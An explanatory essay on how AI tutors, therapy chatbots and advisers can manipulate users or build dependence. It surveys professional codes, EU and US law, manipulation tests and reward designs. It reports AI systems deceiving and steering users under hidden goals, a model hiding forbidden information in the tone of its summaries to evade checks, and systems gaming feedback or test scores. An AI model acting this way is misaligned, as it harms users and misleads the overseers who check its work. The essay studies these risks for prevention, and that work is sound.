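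Even professionals who accept a rule can disagree about what it requires. *Values in the Counseling Profession* discusses *Ward v. Wilbanks*, in which Julea Ward, a trainee counsellor, refused on religious grounds to work with a gay client. She asked her supervisor to refer the client elsewhere, which she regarded as a way to avoid imposing her values. Her university saw it as discrimination and expelled her. A trial court sided with the university, an appeals court sent the case back for trial, and the parties settled. The American Counseling Association now tells counsellors not to refer clients solely because of the counsellor's own values.

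Serious abuses have also continued for years in professions with ethical codes. In the Tuskegee study, doctors from the US Public Health Service withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis long after it became widely available. The study ended in 1972, after a journalist exposed it.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code used to let psychologists follow the law if they could not otherwise resolve a conflict between the law and their ethical duties. The association removed this option in 2010. In 2015, an independent review it had commissioned concluded that some of its officials had colluded with the US Defense Department to keep its interrogation guidelines loose. Some of those named in the review disputed this. In 2016, the association added an explicit ban on taking part in torture to the code.

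These cases show that a profession can fail to police its members, though not how often the codes prevent harm. A system that relies on complaints is also especially weak against manipulation, because a person who has been successfully manipulated may see nothing to complain about. Bob, for example, would probably defend the recommender that turned him into a believer.

### What could a developer borrow?

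The professions use several of the same safeguards, and most have a plausible counterpart for AI.

| Safeguard | In human practice | A possible version for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goals agreed in advance | Counsellor and client write a plan and review it | The user sets the goal, and the system asks before changing it |
| Disclosed methods | The therapist explains exposure before starting | The system explains what a difficult exercise is for and what the alternatives are |
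| Freedom to leave | The client can end counselling | The user can cancel in one step, without pleas to stay |
| No gain from dependence | Therapists avoid conflicts of interest and don't ask clients for testimonials | The company keeps retention and praise out of the reward and out of choices between versions |
| Outside supervision | Committees review research and hear complaints | Independent experts read a sample of conversations |
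| A planned end | The therapist stops when treatment is no longer needed | Sessions stop on an agreed date unless a review supports continuing |

Training could reward a chatbot for disclosing its methods, with a second model scoring whether each reply explains its purpose. The second model could also check whether the reply mentions the main opposing views, as the Beutelsbach principles require. But a chatbot could score well on both with a stock sentence. The other safeguards work better as deployment rules, which restrict what the system can do regardless of its scores. For example, the planner in the Taipei trial could set only the difficulty of exercises.

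The threat of losing a licence is harder to apply to a chatbot. It gives therapists a reason to behave well even when nobody is watching, because they could lose their livelihood. A developer can penalise a chatbot for a violation during training, but only if the scoring system detects it, and the model in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment learned to break the rule undetected. Legal liability therefore has to fall on the company, which can pay damages and change the product.

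The APA also allows psychologists to consider their own conscience, which may stop a therapist in a situation that no rule covers. Training can give a model habits that partly serve the same purpose, but further training on a badly chosen reward can remove them.

AI makes supervision easier in some respects. A company can keep a complete record of what its chatbot told each client, whereas a therapist usually works unobserved. Reading those records would invade clients' privacy unless they had agreed to it. The company can also test a new version on thousands of simulated clients before release.

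Courts or regulators could also adapt the presumption from *Allcard*. If someone who relies on a counselling chatbot buys a more expensive subscription on its advice, the company might have to show that the user decided freely. This would spare users from having to prove manipulation when the relationship may have affected their judgement.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Guidance from the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* breaks the main ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

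1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

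Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A company can break the ban without intending to manipulate anyone. The Commission's example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they let it game human feedback, which is close to what Williams and colleagues observed. But the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent likely harm. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because they carry the heaviest fines.

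A chatbot that learned to encourage vulnerable users to steal or drink could plausibly meet all four conditions. The hypothetical tutor that made a student dependent on it is a harder case. It deceived the student about other tutors, but a regulator might not consider the loss of some exam points significant harm. However, *Recital 29* of the Act, which helps courts interpret the ban, does include harm that builds up over time.

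Under the same recital, the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation that follows medical standards, such as getting explicit consent. An AI therapist could therefore use exposure exercises, and the distress they cause would not by itself break the ban. The recital has no similar passage on teaching, so the developer of an AI tutor would have to rely on the four conditions.

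### American state laws

American states have mostly regulated who may offer therapy rather than how AI systems influence people. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, an early example in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let an AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically, but they can use one to prepare notes or analyse anonymised progress data. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

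If a professional uses AI to help with recorded or transcribed sessions, the client must agree in writing to the specific purpose of the AI. Accepting general terms of use, as people do when they sign up for an app, does not count as consent.

Illinois law bars professionals from offering something like Therabot as therapy, even if staff supervise it and a trial has shown benefits. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), the law's aims include protecting patients and the jobs of human providers. The law exempts public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, but it is unclear how this applies to a general chatbot that comforts a distressed user. A ban on specialised products could push people towards general chatbots not designed for treatment.

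Nevada adopted a similar law in 2025, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists five more states that have followed, including Colorado and Maine. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* explains that Tennessee and Idaho prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, while Utah allows mental health chatbots that make the required disclosures.

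Utah's law comes closest to regulating what companies optimise. According to Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*, it prohibits advertising targeted using what users tell the chatbot. Companies also gain a legal defence if, among other things, they involved a licensed therapist in development and have procedures that put users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement metrics. The defence gives companies a reason to keep engagement out of the reward, though a written procedure doesn't prove they have done so.

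About a dozen states had also passed laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026. Oregon's, which takes effect in January 2027, will require operators to disclose that users are talking to an AI. If a conversation shows signs of suicidal thinking, operators will have to interrupt it and refer the user to crisis services. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), users will be able to sue for $1,000 per violation, so enforcement will not depend entirely on regulators.

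### Advisories and developers' own rules

Professional bodies can advise the public about AI but cannot discipline a chatbot. In November 2025, the APA issued a health advisory warning people not to substitute general chatbots or wellness apps for care from a qualified professional. The American Counseling Association plans to cover AI in separate guidelines that it can update quickly, according to NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics*.

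AI developers have written codes for their own models. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its model Claude should not flatter users or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming, for example, might endorse it. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by hiding relevant facts, and should support users' relationships with other people.

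Anthropic uses its constitution in training, so a code like those of the professions is already part of the training signal there. However, the constitution's tests face familiar objections. The hypothetical student who came to depend on the tutor might sincerely endorse that reliance, even after thinking about it. A model may also fail to identify anything to hide, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues suggests. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

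The developer also writes the rules, trains the model on them and decides whether it has followed them. Publishing the rules lets outsiders compare them with how the model behaves, but outsiders can't check private conversations unless the developer or a user shares them.

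## Which tests tell beneficial influence from manipulation?

An outsider who could read a chatbot's private conversations would still need a way to tell manipulation from help. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, but it is hard to settle on one because the everyday word covers different kinds of behavior. People use it when someone misleads another person by exaggerating the benefits of a choice, and also when someone wears another person down by nagging, sulking or making them feel guilty.

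### Accounts of manipulation

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. A subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking would be a clear case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), this definition is too narrow, because few everyday tactics bypass a person's reasoning completely. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and smart clothes at a job interview.

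A narrower version of the test is whether the influence is hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions. They think its deepest harm is to people's autonomy. Their definition covers a chatbot that secretly promotes a product. But people usually notice a guilt trip, so the definition would often exclude it, even though most people would call it manipulative.

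In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as a kind of trickery, an attempt to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. A guilt trip fits this account if the guilt is out of proportion to what the person did. Philosophers disagree about whether the belief or emotion has to be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. The first version is easier to apply to AI, because a reviewer can check whether a claim was false but can't easily find out what a chatbot takes to be true.

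Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. The doctor hides nothing and tells no lies, so Faden, Beauchamp and King classify this as manipulation by pressure, somewhere between persuasion and coercion.

In 2025, Noggle tried to explain trickery and pressure with a single account of manipulation, arguing that both work by inducing mistakes. People under pressure make the mistake of acting against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition of manipulation will work, and thinks we can only judge how closely a case resembles the clearest examples. Michael Klenk regards manipulators as negligent because they don't care whether their method shows the other person a reason to change. Klenk's account fits a chatbot trained on ratings rather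 well, since a reply can raise the rating whether or not it gives the user a reason.

### Four things to measure

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues found four ideas in definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. These are closer to something a developer could measure.

A developer can look for an *incentive* by drawing a diagram of what affects what during training. If a path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user's beliefs or habits, the system has an incentive to change them. A companion app rewarded for minutes of use has this incentive, but so does a program that orders maths exercises to improve students' results, which would be useless without it. A model can also manipulate people without such an incentive, for example by imitating manipulative dialogue in novels.

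*Intent* here means that the system behaves as if it were planning for an effect, whether or not it has a mind. One possible check is to change how its actions affect people and see whether it adapts. Suppose a developer retrains the companion app in a simulation where pleas no longer keep users online but jokes do. If the app switches to jokes, its behaviour was directed at keeping users online. There is no agreed way to measure intent in language models.

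Researchers can assess *covertness* by asking users what they thought the system was doing. But users may misunderstand the system, and asking whether an app changed them may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and accept it have been persuaded, while those who know about it and don't accept it have been coerced. Guilt trips are hard to classify this way, because someone can recognise and resent one, be free to refuse, and still give in.

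Measuring *harm* means comparing how people fared with how they would have fared otherwise, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline. Manipulation can also benefit the person manipulated, as when a teacher manipulates a student into taking a course that opens up better careers. The absence of harm therefore doesn't show that the method was acceptable.

### Five cases

Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, people can do without an agreed definition and examine the particular feature that makes an influence look manipulative. The table below does this for five invented cases:

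- A Socratic tutor asks questions until the student finds the answer.
- A therapist takes a client who fears crowds into a busy shop.
- A fitness coach tells a client that skipping a run lets their children down.
- A kind doctor gives a patient with back pain a sugar pill and calls it a strong painkiller.
- A companion app tells users who say goodbye that it will be lonely without them.

The answers are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

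| Test | Tutor | Therapist | Guilt coach | Placebo | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the method still work if disclosed? | Yes | Yes | Often | Less well | Often |
| Did the person agree to the aim beforehand? | Not always | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would they endorse the change once the influence had faded? | Usually | Usually | Possibly | Possibly | Probably not |
| Does the change respond to reasons? | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
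| Can the person act without the helper? | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
| Does an independent measure improve? | Usually | Usually | Often | Possibly | Possibly |

The disclosure test catches the doctor's lie but misses the coach's use of guilt, which can work even on people who recognise it. The test can also count against good teaching. If a tutor sets a problem to expose a common misconception, announcing the misconception first would spoil the exercise. The tutor could disclose the method without spoiling the exercise by telling students at the start of the course that some problems will be traps.

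One test is whether the person agreed beforehand. If they need to agree only to the aim, both the coach and the doctor pass, because the client wanted to get fitter and the patient wanted less pain. But neither the client nor the patient agreed to the method, so a developer would have to ask about methods as well. Even then, the test would count against a tutor whose pupil never chose to study maths.

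Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they want to spend on a service next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. The later answer is more trustworthy if the influence has had time to fade. Someone who has been away from the companion app for a month, for example, can judge it without receiving its pleading messages. But successful therapy is supposed to have lasting effects, so its influence may still shape the person's answer.

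A reviewer could test whether a change responds to reasons by introducing new evidence. A client who runs for their health should stop if a doctor says running is damaging their knee, while one who runs to avoid guilt may carry on. The therapist only partly passes this test, because a client can know that a shop is safe and still be afraid of it until they have been inside. The test can also miss selective truth-telling. Carroll and colleagues give the example of discouraging someone from boarding a plane by mentioning real, recent crashes. The traveller is responding to evidence, but the speaker chose that evidence to mislead.

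One test is whether a person can act alone, and it counts against the companion app. But a client who has learned to feel guilty without prompting would pass because they no longer need the coach, and someone with a failing memory may always need reminders without anyone manipulating them.

The coach passes a test based on an independent measure of fitness whenever the client gets fitter, even if the coach manipulated the client. A good result can justify manipulation, but it is still manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to return. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would think the friend was right, but would still have preferred an honest way of helping her.

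The coach is the hardest case because it clearly fails only the test about reasons. A developer who averaged the six answers would probably approve it, so it would be safer to investigate any clear failure that concerns the method, however good the results are.

### Do people notice?

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 233 people considered hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that might not exist or a habit of blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT‑4o agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. One version of the agent tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal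 plus a list of psychological tactics.

| | Helpful agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option: purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option: emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the agent helpful: purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the agent helpful: emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive: purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
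| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive: emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's summary gives somewhat different figures for purchases, including 35.8% for the helpful agent, but the gap is still large. For emotional problems, people found the agent with only a hidden goal almost exactly as helpful as the honest one. Nobody asked them directly about ulterior motives, so some may have had suspicions they didn't mention. They also had no money or friendships at stake, and might have been more careful in real life.

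Giving the agent a list of tactics didn't make people more likely to switch to a harmful option, though it seems to have made the agent easier to detect when the decision was about a purchase. A reviewer who looked only for well-known tricks might therefore miss a manipulative agent that had been given only a goal.

### The same tactics with a better aim

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, varied the chatbot's aim and kept its method the same. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK, who each chose an everyday question to discuss with GPT‑4o. Some chatbots had a hidden aim, either harmful or prosocial. On spending, for example, the harmful aim was to promote sponsored products and the prosocial one was to point out cheaper alternatives. Both kinds had instructions to conceal the aim, steer towards it and use tactics such as guilt, flattery or fear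 of missing out when they seemed useful. Other chatbots had no hidden aim and presented balanced arguments.

Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows the average change. Where there was a hidden aim, a positive number means that participants moved towards it on average.

| Hidden aim | Chatbot without personal details | Chatbot with personal details |
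|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.70 | +10.38 |
| Prosocial | −2.77 | −0.36 |
| None | +3.45 | −0.50 |

Individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Knowing a participant's personality and values made no detectable difference to how much the chatbot influenced them. Shen and colleagues suggest that prosocial aims had little effect because many people already agreed with those aims and so had less room to change.

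The harmful and prosocial chatbots both concealed what they were trying to do and had the same tactics available for getting past people's objections. A reviewer who measured only belief change would still flag the harmful ones and clear the prosocial ones, which shows how easily a measure of results can overlook the method. A good aim does not make that method legitimate, just as a doctor's kindness does not make a false description of a sugar pill true. This is an ethical judgement that the belief scores can't prove.

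Two trained readers did recognise the method when they rated a small sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for pursuit of a hidden aim. Conversations with a hidden aim averaged 4.54 and the others 1.42, and those with prosocial aims also scored high. The readers agreed well about whether there was a hidden aim (0.80 out of 1), but less well about how manipulative a conversation was (0.61) or which tactic a reply used (0.47). A language model's ratings separated the two groups less clearly, with averages of 2.17 and 1.17.

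Earlier methods for detecting manipulative language did not track belief change well. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from their initial rating and the conversation transcript. The predicted and actual changes had correlations of about 0.4, so the models could partly predict whose beliefs would change. This result doesn't show whether they could distinguish good reasons from manipulation.

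### Tests for now and tests for later

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a similar gap between method and effect in a larger study. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes *process harm*, which comes from undermining someone's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which depends on what the person then believes or does. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements, while a comparison group read cards that presented only one side.

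In the policy conversations, a language model checked each reply for eight manipulative cues, such as false promises and appeals to fear. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a covert goal and told not to deceive. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy, and both did so more often than the cards.

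Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. Guilt may backfire, or the model may have used it when people were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure method and effect separately.

Before the first conversation, a developer can check for incentives to manipulate and record the user's agreement. During the conversation, a reviewer or another model can score each reply for false claims, appeals to guilt and attempts to hide the aim. Developers could use these scores to penalise individual replies, but a model penalised for eight cues may learn to manipulate in a way they don't cover, or mislead by telling the truth selectively, as in the plane crash example.

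Three tests take longer, often weeks or months: whether the person endorses the influence after it has faded, whether they can act alone, and whether they improve on an independent measure. By then, the system may have influenced thousands of other people in the same way.

A company could test the effect of disclosure sooner by telling a random half of willing users what the chatbot will try to persuade them of and how, then comparing the two halves at the end of the session. If the chatbot changed minds only in the uninformed half, its influence probably depended on concealment. The guilt coach might work equally well in both halves, so a reviewer would still have to read what the coach said and judge whether a missed run deserved that much guilt.

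## Can a system be rewarded for a person's skill but not for their dependence?

It takes weeks to find out whether someone can act alone, and by then training may already have reinforced the behaviour that made them dependent. A developer could instead try to design a reward that doesn't increase when a person becomes more dependent. This is difficult because a lesson changes both what a student can do and what they think of the tutor, and an ordinary reward may reflect both.

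### Rewarding one route

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, separate such effects with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. If a developer rewards a tutor for both exam points and ratings, a simple diagram has two routes:

lesson → skill → reward

lesson → opinion of the tutor → reward

A *path-specific objective* keeps the first route and cuts the arrow from the lesson to the opinion. The developer works out what the lesson would have earned if it had changed the student's skill as usual, but the student's opinion had been what it would have been after some default lesson. Training then maximises the expected value of

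U(a, Z(ā))

where U is the total reward, a is the lesson, Z is the student's opinion and ā is the default lesson. Here is an invented example.

| Lesson | Points through skill | Points through opinion | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default lesson | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Give a hint | 5 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Build dependence | 1 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Ordinary training reinforces building dependence. The path-specific reward gives every lesson the same 3 points for opinion, so it favours the hint.

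The tutor could still respond to the student's opinion. In a small test by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a tutor could use a student's existing trust but would gain nothing by increasing it.

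Many lessons affect both a student's skill and their opinion of the tutor. A clear explanation can improve both, and the objective rewards the gain in skill without penalising the better opinion. But if students who trust the tutor practise more, cutting the arrow also removes the credit for that extra practice. And if the lesson that teaches most also creates dependence, training will still reinforce it.

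The method is therefore safe only if the student's opinion is *stable*, meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tried the method on the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues. The method slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

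A developer would also need to know a great deal:

- Which arrows belong in the diagram.
- How large each effect is. Over a whole course, no experiment can measure this without further assumptions, because nobody can observe a student who had the hint but holds the opinion they would have formed without it.
- What the student's opinion is, which a questionnaire captures only roughly.
- Which changes the system should have no incentive to cause. In the recommender test, the researchers protected users' interests but let the program build loyalty, since a company may fairly earn loyalty through good service. In a tutor, loyalty could be a sign of dependence.

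Therapy is harder still, because treatment may aim to change the part of a person that seems to need protection, as with the man who saw no point in outings.

### When building reliance pays

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how reliance grows when a system that can only give advice is rewarded for approval. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

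ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and no fading, ε rises from 0 to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.271. Each step is smaller because less independent behaviour remains. With δ at 0.05, the figures are 0.10, 0.185 and 0.257, and ε eventually levels off at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds.

In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. The second costs c in approval now. But Oberman assumes that people who rely on the adviser rate it more highly, by α for each unit of ε. Starting from no reliance, one such message adds αη to the next round's reward, and less to each later round as reliance fades. It pays if the discount factor γ is high enough:

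γ > c/(αη + c(1 − δ))

If α is 1, c and η are both 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, the threshold for γ is 0.5. When γ is 0.45, the adviser does best by always answering helpfully. When γ is 0.55, it does best by building reliance for two rounds and then stopping.

The length of a session can also determine whether the adviser gains by building reliance. Suppose η is only 0.01, γ is 0.95 and reliance returns to zero after each session. A reliance-building message still lowers the adviser's reward by 0.1. If the adviser sends it at the start of a fifteen-round session, it adds back about 0.097 over the remaining rounds, so the adviser does better without it. In a sixteen-round session it adds back about 0.102, which is enough to make up for the loss.

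The result depends on the assumption that reliance raises approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Claude and found that those with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than usual. This fits the assumption but doesn't test it, because it doesn't show that the same person's ratings rose as their reliance grew.

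### Caps and resets

One of the two safeguards Oberman compares is a cap that keeps ε below a fixed level whatever the adviser does. In the paper's main example, a person values a hard task, the adviser always recommends an easier one, and ε is the share of the hard task's value that the person loses. A cap of 0.2 therefore guarantees that the person keeps at least 80% of that value. However, the adviser may still gain by building reliance up to the cap, and the cap can't undo harm from advice the person has already followed. It is also unclear how a developer would enforce a cap on someone's habits, though limiting how many decisions a user can bring to the system each week might come close.

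A reset returns ε to a low level at regular intervals. Oberman equates this with wiping the system's memory. If the interval is short enough, the system never benefits overall from building reliance. But a reset doesn't limit how much reliance can build up within one session. Wiping the system's memory also leaves the person's habits in place. A student who has stopped checking her answers, for example, is unlikely to start again just because the tutor's memory was wiped.

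Without those records, a tutor couldn't track which mistakes a student keeps making or how much help she needed last week, so it couldn't reduce that help over a term. A school could delete the conversations but keep the results of independent tests. Letting the tutor write its own summary would be riskier, since the model in the loan experiment learned to convey forbidden information through the tone of its summaries.

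### What the reliance model leaves out

The model assumes that people either follow advice or act as if they had never heard it. It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan. Oberman gives the example of a driver who is told to turn, infers that there must be traffic ahead and chooses another route. A student who hears a hint and works out her own method does the same, which is what a good tutor hopes for. The model also treats her skill as fixed, so it doesn't improve with lessons or decline with disuse. The model can therefore be used to estimate the harm from dependence, but not to weigh that harm against what the student learns.

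*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models how skill and reliance change together. In the model, people gain skill by doing tasks themselves and lose it by delegating them, and they delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do alone. Depending on where they start, they end up either highly skilled and independent or unskilled and fully reliant. A more capable AI improves performance at first, but it also widens the range of starting points from which people end up unskilled and reliant.

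The model isn't fitted to data from real learners, and its extreme outcomes partly reflect its simple equations. But people in the model can become dependent even though the AI has no incentive to make them so. If real people behave even roughly this way, removing that incentive will not be enough to prevent dependence, and someone will also have to check what people can do alone.

### Tests without the system

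Developers can't calculate a path-specific reward exactly for a real course, but they can reward results that reliance doesn't improve, such as scores on the unaided exam in the Taipei trial. These results may also depend on the kind of help people get. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, people practised fractions with or without GPT‑5, then tried problems alone. Those who had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had practised without it. The GPT‑5 users chose what to ask for, so the hints may not explain the difference.

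The system should be rewarded for improving what people can do alone, not for the difference its help makes. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses that difference to guide a system that shares control of a simulated car with a learner. The system steers learners towards situations where help makes the most difference to beginners, and is designed to help less in those situations. In a racing test with ten people per group, people trained this way improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as people trained with ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but had about twice as many collisions. The experiment took about an hour and did not test whether the skills lasted.

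Rewarding a system over the long term for the difference its help makes could encourage dependence. If a learner scores 80 with help and 40 alone, the difference is 40. If their score alone then falls to 20 while their score with help stays at 80, the difference grows to 60, and the reward grows with it. The system in the driving tests couldn't increase its reward this way, because Srivastava and colleagues had estimated the difference from other beginners and kept the estimate fixed.

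Rewarding unaided scores also leaves loopholes. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, cite evidence that, under pressure from tests, some American teachers narrowed their lessons to the tested material or focused on pupils near a pass mark. Some schools also influenced which pupils took the test. An AI tutor could similarly influence who takes an exam by discouraging weaker students until they drop out.

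Who marks the test also matters. Dee and colleagues studied New York's high school exit exams, which teachers at a pupil's own school used to mark. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below important cutoffs. The inflation stopped in 2012, when teachers from other schools began marking the exams. The researchers found little sign that pay or school ratings explained the inflation, and think many teachers wanted to save pupils from failing. An inflated score made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for an advanced diploma, apparently because some pupils moved on without mastering the basics.

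A developer should therefore use markers the tutor can't contact, though the tutor might still influence them through its students. If a language model marks the essays, for example, the tutor could learn to teach phrases that the model overrates.

### Help that fades

Teachers often give a beginner a lot of help and then gradually withdraw it. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a simple version for workplace training, in which the system restricts the help learners can request once they begin an independent attempt. Restricting help at a fixed point is easy to enforce, but a learner may not be ready. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) points out that human teachers also find it hard to judge when to withdraw support.

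Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built a programming tutor that adjusts its help during the lesson. For each decision in a task, it first points to where the answer is. If the learner doesn't use this help, it adds a hint, then a contrasting example, and finally gives the answer to that one decision. Once the learner uses the help, the tutor returns to the lightest level. In a test with 131 adults, it gave the full answer in one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for a tutor designed only to ask questions. Learners also found it less frustrating.

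The tutor had to decide when to reduce its help even though learners often didn't answer its questions. Hou and colleagues found that learners coped with less help when their last message had addressed the decision they were working on, even if the message showed little depth. The tutor can use this sign as a guide, but it would make a poor reward, because a tutor rewarded for withdrawing help could count any relevant remark as progress, or give far too much help in the first week so that it had more to withdraw.

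A developer could also award fewer points when learners rely more on the AI for an answer. In the experiment described in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), some learners earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only guided help, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 if they had asked for the answer. This gives learners a reason to try first. But if a developer trained a tutor to maximise its learners' points, the tutor could include the answer in its guided help, and the learners would still earn all 10 points.

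### Rewarding a successful ending

Professional codes require therapists to end treatment that a client no longer needs. A developer could build this into training by rewarding the system only if a person stops using it and is still well six months later, so that it would get no reward for keeping someone dependent.

Some public authorities have paid drug treatment services partly by results. *Drug treatment service procurement*, a systematic review, found that this did not improve recovery. Waiting times were longer, and fewer people completed treatment without later coming back, although more people abstained during treatment. These findings give little reason to expect that rewarding discharge alone would produce better care, though they don't show that the services were gaming the payments.

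An AI counsellor could raise its success rate by declaring people well too soon, dropping those who are hard to help, or making clients ashamed to return. If the developer counted only returns, a client too ashamed to come back would look the same as one who had recovered. The developer could reduce these problems by counting everyone who started, including those who dropped out, and having someone independent contact them later. The system should also have no say in who can start. Even with these precautions, rewarding discharge would suit only problems that treatment can resolve. Someone with a chronic illness may need help for years, and the reward would count each of those years as a failure.
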